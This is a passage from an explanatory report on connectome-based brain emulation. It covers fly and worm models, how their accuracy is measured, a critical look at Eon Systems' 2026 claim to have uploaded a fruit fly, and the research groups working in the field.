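Others point to how the research is organised. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the field needed something like an Allen Institute for the worm, because no single laboratory had all the necessary skills. In 2023, another group proposed using perturbation to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments but didn't publish a budget. Poor organisation may be why nobody has collected the missing data, so the two explanations are compatible.

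Missing data is therefore the best of these explanations, but it covers two problems. Modellers don't know the right values for the connections in their models, and the models leave out some connections altogether, such as the signals Randi and colleagues detected outside the synapses. More recordings would help with the first problem, but the second also requires a map of those signals. The explanation will remain untested until someone builds a model using both the recordings and the map.

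### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The 2024 fly model has even less biological detail than most worm models. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built it from the FlyWire map in five steps.

1. **Wiring.** They included all 127,400 neurons that people had proofread by then, with more than 50 million synapses.
2. **Neurons.** They made every neuron an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and then can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.
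3. **Strengths.** They assumed that a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five.
4. **Signs.** Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the electron-microscope images. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.
5. **Scale.** They chose one number, the effect of a single synapse, for the whole brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took all the other values from earlier research.

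Two equations describe each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T, dg/dt = −g / τ

The first is the usual leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with g for the input arriving through the neuron's synapses. T is 20 milliseconds, and τ, which sets how quickly that input fades, is 5. When a connected neuron fires, g changes after a short delay by

number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

Suppose an excitatory neuron with *n* synapses onto another fires 100 times a second. Each spike adds 0.275*n* millivolts to g, which fades over about 5 milliseconds, so g averages 0.275*n* × 100 × 0.005, or about 0.14*n*. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single input neuron would need about 51 synapses to raise the average voltage to the threshold. A neuron with five synapses would supply about a tenth of that rise and affect firing only in combination with other inputs.

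The model needs no training, and its neurons do not fire until researchers activate some of them. Researchers can activate the neurons that detect sugar, for example, and see which others start to fire. They can also silence a neuron to find out whether the response depends on it.

The model does well on wiring and timing by the 2025 report's standard for a minimal emulation, but it falls short on cell types because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

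### What "95% accurate" means

The model's overall accuracy in the paper is 91%, the share of its 164 predictions that agreed with experiments, although press accounts have put it at 95%. Of the 164 predictions, 106 come from a single test.

In that test, Shiu and colleagues used flies engineered so that red light would activate one chosen type of neuron. They checked whether each fly lifted the largest segment of its proboscis, which MN9 controls, and compared the results with the model's predictions for 106 cell types.

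| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be where the press figure comes from. But only 14 of the types made flies extend the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would cause extension did so, though it missed the other 4 of the 14.

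The 58 predictions outside this test covered a wider range of questions, and about 49 of them (84%) were correct. For example, earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar, and for three of those, silencing the neuron in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%.

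Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had suspected that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to block its response to strong sugar. When the team activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar, but flies still responded to strong sugar.

The grooming tests are particularly useful because the team had set the model's one adjustable number using the feeding circuit. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and calcium imaging confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. The second group also excites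 three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which could explain the difference, but the team hadn't yet tested this in flies.

The researchers also shuffled the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar neurons always activated MN9 with the real strengths, but did so in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths. The model's success therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having a realistic number of neurons and synapses.

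### Where the fly model fails

Several of the errors have a likely explanation. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it wouldn't. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which normally suppresses the feeding circuit. That second neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron, so Usnea may signal through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

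The results depend heavily on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. In flies it can excite or inhibit them, and about 24% of the brain's neurons probably release it. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the strength of every synapse by 30% mattered less, and accuracy stayed at 85% or above.

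Shiu and colleagues don't expect their fly model's firing rates to be accurate, and they mostly tested only whether a neuron would respond or whether a behaviour depended on it. Randi and colleagues used a harder test in the worm. They tested whether its wiring could be used to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to each of the others. The two results therefore don't show that a connectome is more informative in flies than in worms. A fair comparison would require the same test in both animals.

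Good results for feeding and grooming don't mean that the rest of the simulated brain is right. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that, in a simplified mathematical model of the fly brain, small groups of neurons work largely independently, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If real fly brains work this way, a model could be accurate about feeding but badly wrong about sleep or courtship.

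*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) used a newer version of FlyWire with 139,248 neurons and reversed the signs of 44 of them. It reports that the resulting model fully reproduced 8 of 13 results from the original paper, partly reproduced 3, and did not reproduce 2. Because of the changes, this wasn't an exact replication, but it suggests that some of the original findings depend on details of the map and the model.

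### Training the unknown values on a task

Another way to handle unknown values is to assume that the circuit does something useful and find values that let it do so. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model repeated the wiring of a small region across the eye, whose circuits form a regular pattern of columns. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

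The wiring and the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) stayed fixed. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a response speed, and connections between the same two types shared a strength per synapse. That left 734 parameters to fit, compared with well over a million if the connections had been unknown.

The team trained the network on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image. A second, smaller network computed each estimate using only the activity of the model's neurons at that instant, so it couldn't detect motion by comparing frames itself. The team used no recordings of neurons in training, so all the existing recordings were available for testing.

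They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the version that did best on the task was correct for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells, two well-known groups of motion detectors that respond to moving bright edges and moving dark edges respectively. Among their errors, the best models predicted that a brief flash of light would excite a cell called Tm4, but in real flies the flash inhibits it.

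In control tests, versions with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted light and dark preferences well, so the perfect score on those 32 types is little evidence that the training helped. But these versions did poorly at predicting which cells detect motion and in which direction. Trained models given only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring, also predicted activity poorly, so the model needed both the connectome and training on the task to predict motion detection well.

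The wiring and the training task together didn't always determine how a cell would behave in the model. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies, but in the 50 trained versions of the model, some preferred upward motion, some downward, and some neither. Task performance was a weak guide to which group was right, since the average error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%. But a single recording from a T4c cell could rule out the wrong groups, and the remaining versions also correctly predicted the preferences of two other cell types.

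Lappalainen and colleagues argue that their approach works best when each neuron connects to few of the others, because this leaves fewer unknown values. They tested this with artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. Real brains have sparse connections, which is encouraging for larger models. However, anyone building a model also has to know what a circuit is for, which is much less clear for most of the brain than for motion detection.

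### Realistic bodies with artificial controllers

Simulated flies that walk and fly convincingly can make it seem that researchers have copied the fly's brain better than they have. Vaxenburg and colleagues published one of the best of these simulations in 2025. The fly's body has 67 segments, its joints allow 102 kinds of movement, and the simulation includes the forces of air on its wings and the grip of its feet. An artificial neural network, not a copy of the fly's brain, controls the body. The team trained the network partly by having it imitate real flies' movements and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. The simulated fly can make sharp turns in the air and fly through a winding trench without crashing.

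The controller contains no map of the fly's neurons. Its performance is good evidence that the simulated body is realistic, but almost no evidence about how a fly's brain produces the same movements. It is a simulation of the fly's behaviour, in the narrower sense of "simulation".

Researchers have started combining such bodies with models of the brain. NeuroMechFly, another detailed body, first learned to walk with the alternating three-legged gait of real flies. A 2024 version added vision and smell, and used Lappalainen's model to process the simulated fly's visual input as it followed another fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller based on the wiring of the fly's whole brain. The same year, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly body connected to a brain model.

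A trained controller built on a connectome doesn't necessarily work like the animal. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network that has a fly's connections but can change the strength of each one. After training, it could add numbers such as 38 and 45, a task the wiring didn't evolve to do. With so many adjustable strengths, a network may learn to walk using a mechanism very different from a fly's. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare its internal activity with recordings from flies, or perturb the same neurons in both.

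### Nerve cords and fish

Shiu's team chose feeding partly because the whole circuit, from taste neurons to muscles, lies within the FlyWire brain map. Walking also depends on the nerve cord, which FlyWire doesn't include but the newer maps of male and female flies do.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model based on the female map, with 172,433 neurons. The model keeps every value from Shiu's model unchanged. This is a stricter test than fitting new values, because the builders couldn't adjust them to get the behaviour they wanted. The paper also describes earlier simulations of the nerve cord's wiring that identified a small circuit able to generate the rhythm of walking.

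Models of larval zebrafish are less complete because the fish's wiring map isn't finished. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two from 2024 that each cover one behaviour. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps the fish hold its eyes still, and used the synapse counts to build a simple model of average firing rates. They compared the model with calcium imaging from 20 other fish, and it correctly predicted how strongly the neurons in each group would respond to eye position. One fish's wiring was enough to predict a general feature of the circuit in others, though not the exact activity of each cell.

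Liu and colleagues based the other, simZFish, on recordings instead of a connectome. Each unit in its network represents a population of similar neurons. The network controls a simulated fish with seven body segments and two cameras for eyes. When water carries a real fish along, the fish sees its surroundings move and swims to stay in place. The simulated fish did the same, and so did a robot that the team tested in moving water.

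### The models compared

| Model | Includes | Leaves out | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (2018) | Worm's neurons, muscles and body | Signals from the body back to the neurons | Movement, against videos of worms |
| BAAIWorm | 136 detailed worm neurons, muscles, body and surroundings | More than half of the neurons, and neuropeptides | Correlations in neural activity, and zigzag movement towards a chemical |
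| Simeon and colleagues | Patterns in recordings of 284 worms | Wiring, senses and body | Later parts of the same recordings |
| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 fly neurons, synapse counts and predicted signs | Gap junctions, neuromodulators, spontaneous firing and body | 164 predictions, mostly about feeding |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 45,669 neurons of the fly's visual system, with 734 trained values | The rest of the brain, gap junctions and neuromodulators | Recordings from 26 studies |
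| Vaxenburg and colleagues | Detailed fly body and a trained artificial network | The fly's neurons and wiring | Walking and flight, against real flies |
| Female brain and nerve cord | 172,433 fly neurons, with the values from Shiu's model | The same cell biology as Shiu's model | Sensorimotor behaviour in three settings |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | About 3,000 zebrafish neurons and their synapse counts | Individual spikes and the rest of the brain | Recordings from 20 other fish |
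| simZFish | Populations of zebrafish neurons, body and eyes | Individual neurons and synapses | Swimming behaviour, neural recordings and a robot |

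## Was a fruit fly's brain uploaded in 2026, and what would count as proof?

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that seemed to run on a digital copy of a fly's brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon had connected an existing brain model to an existing simulated body, and most of what made the fly look alive came from the body's software.

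### What the founders claimed

The left side of the video showed the fly walking through a sandpit towards slices of banana, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and then eating. The right side showed flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed the behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" in an announcement that Human Progress reprinted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg as saying that Eon considered this "a real uploaded animal".

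Andregg also cited "91% behavior accuracy". TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a copy of a report from The Verge, points out that Eon never explained the figure. The number matches the overall accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' brain model. If it comes from there, it describes a model without a body, and nobody had measured how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

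### How the parts fit together

On 10 March, the company published a much more cautious technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was the 2024 model by Philip Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. The body was NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and runs in a physics simulator. The two exchanged information in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the software activates matching sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates neurons that detect touch on the antennae.
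2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as "go forward".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The fly's movement changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

| Behaviour | Signal from the brain model | Supplied by the body's controllers |
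|---|---|---|
| Walking | A neuron called oDN1 sets the forward speed | The gait and the movement of all six legs |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction | The steps that turn the body |
| Grooming | Neurons linked to antennal grooming start it | The strokes of the front legs |
| Feeding | The motor neuron MN9 starts it | The feeding movement |

The brain model therefore influenced when the simulated fly acted, while the controllers determined how it moved. The controllers had learned to imitate real flies before Eon connected them to the brain model. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and the demonstration included none of them. Andregg said they were missing because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain FlyWire mapped, so Eon couldn't trace its motor neurons.

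Eon's team also had to choose how strongly each event should activate the sensory neurons and how sharply the fly should turn when DNa02 fired. The company acknowledges that it set these values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts. The company's own account is probably more accurate, but on either account the brain model contributed little to the leg movements.

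The fly's vision contributed even less. Eon fed the output of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into the brain model, but described this activity in its post as "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering brain in the video showed the visual model's activity. The brain activity that viewers saw therefore had little effect on the fly shown beside it.

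### The critics and Eon's reply

The Carboncopies Foundation is a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, so it had no reason to want the claim to fail. It argues that a body already able to balance, walk and groom can hide a bad brain model, because the body's controllers will turn even noisy signals into realistic steps. The setting was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A viewer couldn't tell whether the brain model had selected the right action or the software had allowed only one.

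The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston makes a similar case in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. He suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The script is a better comparison than the random signals that Carboncopies Foundation also mentions, because it would start the grooming just as the dust built up. Random signals might produce realistic steps, but they probably wouldn't get that timing right. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) had already shown the body doing a similar task without a connectome.

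The demonstration contained some real biology, since signals had to pass through wiring measured in a fly to get from the dust to the grooming command, and they reached the right output neurons. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested the same circuits against living flies without using a simulated body.

Zeleznikow-Johnston also objects to the word "uploaded", which implies that the thing in the computer is the original fly in a new medium and can do whatever the original could. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

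Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that the fly was a "minimum viable product" with many limitations and that Eon had never called it a perfect replica. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", he said. He also said that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense and could "smell, see, taste", though he had written in his first posts that nobody knew what it experienced. Shiu was more cautious and told The Transmitter that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

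Andregg is right that a copy can be more or less complete. But as Zeleznikow-Johnston replies, if any model with measured wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's and Lappalainen's models already counted in 2024. Eon's announcement would then have been about adding a body, a much smaller achievement than the headlines described.

### What outsiders could check

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported at the launch that the code for the brain model was public but the code linking it to the body was not. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to write the missing code. Working from Eon's post, the hobbyist spent about three days connecting the public brain code to NeuroMechFly and got a five-second clip of a fly that shuffled forwards in hops and turned slightly left.

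Later that spring, The Transmitter reported that Eon still hadn't published exactly how it built the fly. The link between the brain model and the simulated body is the most important part to release, because it would let other researchers replace the brain model with a random network or a three-line script and see whether the fly still found the banana.

### Scoring the demonstration

The 2025 report's criteria for a minimal brain emulation give a more precise verdict than the argument over "upload".

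| Dimension | Minimal requirement | Eon's fly | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | FlyWire's synapse counts, without gap junctions | Mostly |
| Neurons included | Approximately all in the brain | 125,000 to 140,000, depending on the source | Probably |
| Cell types | A diversity of types | Neurons identical except for their connections and sign | No |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Point neurons | Yes |
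| Timing | The timescale of spikes | Individual spikes, though the body receives commands only every 15 milliseconds | Yes, in the brain |
| Plasticity | Not required | None | – |
| Neuromodulation | Not required | None | – |

Whether the neuron count meets the report's 90% threshold depends on the source. The Decoder's figure of over 125,000 could fall just short, while Eon's figure of about 140,000 would pass easily.

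Eon's fly nearly meets the minimal standard but, like Shiu's model, fails the criterion on cell types. Adding a body couldn't change that, because none of the criteria involve a body. The criteria also don't measure accuracy, which has to be tested separately.

### What would count as proof

| Test | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Predicting neural activity that the builders didn't use | The right behaviour with the wrong activity inside |
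| Responding correctly when researchers switch neurons on or off | Activity that looks right but has the wrong causes |
| Behaving correctly in new situations | A recording, or a script written for one setting |
| Learning as the animal does | A fixed set of reflexes |
| Reproducing differences between individuals | A model of flies in general |
| Doing better than the same model with shuffled wiring | A body or trained controller that would work with any network |

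A functional digital twin can pass the first test without a wiring diagram, and a trained controller with no biology in it can pass the third. A convincing emulation would have to pass all six tests with the same model, unadjusted between tests.

The fly's internal compass would make a good first test of the simulation's neural activity. Its neurons form a ring, and the patch of active neurons moves around the ring as the fly turns. Researchers could turn the simulated fly by 90 degrees and check whether the patch moved as far as it does in recordings from real flies. A living fly's activity also varies from one trial to the next, so a sensible pass mark would be how well one recording of a fly predicts a second recording of the same fly.

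*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* describes a strict perturbation test. The researchers wrote down what would count as a pass, then activated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. Seven passed, four failed, and four gave partial or conditional results. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until the team added the missing gap junction by hand.

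Even a pass could be misleading. DNa02, one of the steering neurons in Eon's demonstration, met its criterion by sending stronger signals to the legs on its own side. But activating it in a living fly shortens the strides on that side, so the fly turns towards that side. Without sensory input, the model had no leg activity for DNa02 to reduce, and the simulated fly turned the wrong way. An interface like Eon's would hide this mistake, because its programmers decide which way the fly turns when DNa02 fires.

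**New situations.** The same team recorded the leg commands from successful and unsuccessful runs, then replayed them with the fly facing 30 degrees away from its original direction. In these replays, which used no sensory input, the fly reached an average of 2% of the odour sources in each arena. With working senses, the model reached 94% from the same starting position.

Many viral demonstrations would fail such a test. In September 2026, hobbyists connected the new map of a male fly to video games, including *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked into a demonstration that appeared to play *Beat Saber*, a game about slashing blocks in time with music. Its creator said it was overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what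 it saw, though viewers couldn't have known this from a video of it playing that track.

Researchers could test whether models reproduce both learning and individuality by training ten flies to avoid ten different odours, then mapping each brain and building a model of it. Each model should avoid the odour its own fly had learned to avoid. Random guessing would match about one of the ten models to the right fly. A poor result might mean the model was wrong, or that the map didn't show the changes in synapse strength that store the memory. This test wouldn't work on Eon's fly because it has no plasticity, and the company's post includes no record of what the original fly had learned.

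### Shuffled wiring

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx*, which describes a fly's body connected to a worm's nervous system. They used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into fly leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly.

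A shuffled-wiring control tests whether a model's behaviour depends on the measured wiring. Researchers keep each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits, but give it different partners. If the shuffled model does as well as the original, the measured wiring isn't responsible for the behaviour. When part of the model is trained, both versions must be given the same amount of training.

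*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports such a comparison without any training. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources. They found an average of 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with shuffled wiring. A random walk found 7%.

This is much better evidence than Eon's video, but it doesn't show that the wiring calculated the route. The researchers wrote a rule that compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. The network mainly supplied a single number, the valence, which determined whether and how strongly the fly turned towards the odour. The valence averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring found an average of 0.1 sources. When the researchers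 fixed the valence at 1.44, the same flies found 2.55.

Shuffling also left the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, almost silent. Only 2% of its neurons were active in a recorded run, compared with 77% in the original. A harder control would shuffle the connections but keep overall activity about the same, so that the real wiring would have to outperform a network that was wired incorrectly but still worked.

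### Right behaviour, wrong mechanism

The same model also produced flies that seem to learn but don't. When a real fly smells an odour and is punished, dopamine weakens certain synapses from its Kenyon cells, the mushroom-body neurons whose activity represents the odour. Afterwards the fly avoids that odour. The researchers added this rule to the model and trained 20 simulated flies. All 20 walked to the odour source before training, and all of them turned away afterwards, as real flies would.

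The model passed when judged only on its behaviour. The team then repeated the training with the punishment signal but no odour. A real fly should have no reason to avoid an odour that was absent when it was punished.

| Flies that reached the odour after training | Odour and punishment | Punishment only |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One type of synapse reduced to 15% strength | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

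With the wiring as mapped, the flies avoided the odour whether or not it came with the punishment, so they hadn't learned to connect the two. The learning rule weakens the synapses of active Kenyon cells, and 69% of these cells were firing even without the odour. Weakening one type of synapse in the smell circuit reduced that share to 12%, and the flies then learned only when the odour and the punishment came together.

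The corrected model passes both behavioural tests, but its activity still doesn't match a real fly's. When the odour was present in the arena, 68% of the model's Kenyon cells fired, compared with the 5 to 10% that respond to an odour in a real fly. Part of the gap comes from the simulated odour, which stimulated every smell receptor neuron at once, something a single real odour normally wouldn't do. In tests without the simulated body, more selective odours activated a median of 6.8% of Kenyon cells. The mismatch can't be seen in how the simulated flies walk, only by comparing the model's neurons with recordings from real ones.

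## Who is working on it, and what have they disclosed?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Adding everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. They call the numbers "hard to pinpoint" and don't explain how they arrived at them.

The estimate of 500 depends heavily on who is counted. The 287 researchers who helped proofread the FlyWire map would make up more than half of it, but the proofreading took only 33 person-years, or about six weeks each, and most of these researchers were studying flies rather than trying to emulate them. Two of the report's five authors work in the field they were counting, Philip Shiu at Eon Systems and Anton Arkhipov at the Allen Institute. They are therefore well informed, but they also say they hope the report will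 attract new people, and that appeal sounds stronger if the field is tiny. It is safest to conclude that the field has hundreds of dedicated people, not tens of thousands. The estimate also dates from September 2025, before the largest private investment in this area became public.

### Public institutes and universities

Most scientists who map brains work at public or philanthropic institutions and want to understand brains or treat disease. For them, emulation is at most a distant by-product. The Allen Institute, for example, describes its contribution to the field as a leading role in MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

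These groups publish a lot, including methods that haven't yet produced a map. *Whole Mouse Brain Delipidation, Immunolabeling, and Expansion Microscopy* (Javeri, Ouellette and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory procedure from the Allen Institute and the Janelia research campus for removing the fats from a whole mouse brain, labelling chosen proteins with antibodies and expanding the tissue. Fats scatter light, so removing them lets a microscope image much deeper. Any laboratory with the equipment can try the procedure, but it only prepares the tissue, and someone still has to image the brain and trace its neurons.

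Sharing data openly has also brought in labour. The neuroscientist Sven Dorkenwald and his colleagues built CAVE, a system that lets many people correct and analyse the same map at once. According to the McGovern Institute (2025), a brain research centre at MIT, they opened the MICrONS data to "anybody who wanted to join", and neuroscientists interested in different parts of the circuit came to work on it. When the team later used CAVE for the fly, amateur volunteers joined in and paid proofreaders filled the gaps. A company that kept its images private would have to pay for all of this work.

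Government money supports much of the mapping. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution one of the human brain. The human map would probably be too coarse to show individual synapses, so it wouldn't provide the wiring needed for even a minimal emulation. Private donors contribute too. Princeton scientists led the work on the FlyWire map. Princeton University's *Mapping brain function, safer autonomous vehicles are focus of Schmidt Transformative Technology* (2024) reports that a fund named after Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt is paying for a project at the university to map what the brain's network does.

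Several of the best-known Chinese projects focus on running models rather than mapping tissue. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built BAAIWorm, Fudan University and Sun Yat-sen University ran the two networks with 86 billion neurons, and Zhejiang University built the Darwin Monkey computer. All four institutions have described their work publicly. Zanichelli and colleagues thank 39 experts for their help, including Fudan's Jianfeng Feng.

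### Google's connectomics team

Google's researchers supply much of the software that traces neurons, and they usually publish with academic partners. Their recent work includes the PATHFINDER proofreading system, the ZAPBench forecasting test and, in September 2026, a preliminary set of recordings and images from one zebrafish larva. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) gives a general account of how AI helps map brains. Viren Jain works on connectomics at Google, and Jeff Lichtman is a Harvard neuroscientist who has long collaborated with the team.

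The team's public aim is to map and understand brains. It has not announced a plan to emulate one, though anyone who wanted to try would probably start with its tools and data.

### E11 Bio, Carboncopies and Nectome

E11 Bio, the nonprofit developing protein barcodes, wants mouse connectomes to become routine. One map would be useful, but E11 Bio (2024) argues that researchers must compare many maps to understand how brains differ or what goes wrong in a disorder. Its plans therefore emphasize the price of each map. It estimates that a mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's and says that mapping a mouse brain with existing electron microscopes would cost more than the Human Genome Project.

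E11 Bio is a focused research organisation, a nonprofit that hires a team to solve one engineering problem over a few years and then hand over the results. Zanichelli and colleagues think such organisations and specialised startups may handle the large, coordinated parts of the work better than university laboratories, where researchers advance mainly by publishing their own papers. E11 has published its roadmap and the results of a pilot in mouse hippocampus. The latest dated item on its news page is a podcast interview from October 2025.

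The Carboncopies Foundation promotes emulation as a goal, and much of what it publishes is explanation and criticism, such as its 2026 analysis of Eon's fly.

Nectome is a company that tries to preserve brains well enough for someone to read their structure later. In 2018, MIT cut its research ties with Nectome after the company began taking refundable $10,000 deposits for a future service that would be fatal to customers. Preservation matters to emulation because a scan can't recover what has already decayed, but a well-preserved brain still has to be scanned and mapped. Untapped Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Eon, says that Nectome's leader, Aurelia Song, is also Eon's chief scientist.

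### Eon's plan for a mouse

Unlike most of the groups above, Eon Systems exists to build emulations. An undated version of its website, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, says the team wants to produce "the world's largest connectome and highest-fidelity brain emulation" and eventually "digital human intelligence". The company's advisers include Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the study of the 6502 chip. The site lists Alex Wissner-Gross as a "Founding Advisor", though press reports call him a cofounder.

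When Eon released its fly video in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Untapped Ventures, an Eon investor, gives the same two-year goal in an undated post and says Eon will combine expansion microscopy with extensive recordings of brain activity. The firm has a financial reason to describe Eon favorably, and it credits Shiu with "the first fruit fly brain upload", a stronger term than Shiu himself has used.

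ITC.ua's *ШІ навпаки*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes Wissner-Gross's argument that emulating a mouse is within reach. He wrote that if a simulated fly brain can now turn sensation into action and back again, emulating a mouse is only a question of scale.

There are two problems with this. First, Eon didn't have to map the fly's brain. The wiring came from FlyWire, although The Decoder credits Eon with the mapping. No such map is available for the mouse, so Eon would have to make one or wait for someone else to do it. Second, a mouse brain would be harder to map than its neuron count suggests. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but if E11's figure is right, its brain is 6,500 times as large. Each neuron would then take up about 13 times as much space on average and be correspondingly harder to trace.

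Shiu's model of the fly brain uses identical point neurons, and its best results are for simple reflexes. Nobody knows whether a mouse's cortex, modelled with the same simplifications, would do anything recognisable.

Two years from the announcement is March 2028. E11's plan, already the most ambitious detailed timetable for mapping a mouse brain, ends in late 2029 and covers only the mapping. Eon would also need far more complete recordings of a mouse's brain than anyone has yet made. Only the computing power looks manageable.

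Eon could still announce a mouse emulation by 2028 if it used "emulation" loosely. Researchers have already run a model of the whole mouse cortex with typical connections instead of measured ones, and Eon could attach a similar model to a simulated body. The first things to check would be whether the wiring came from a single mouse and how much of it people had proofread.

As of December 2026, Eon does not appear to have published any mouse data or disclosed how much money it has raised. Nine months is too short for this to count as a failure. But a project that intends to map an entire mouse brain by early 2028 would need many microscopes running soon, which would be hard on a small startup's budget.

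### Flourish: half a billion dollars for the brain's "core algorithm"

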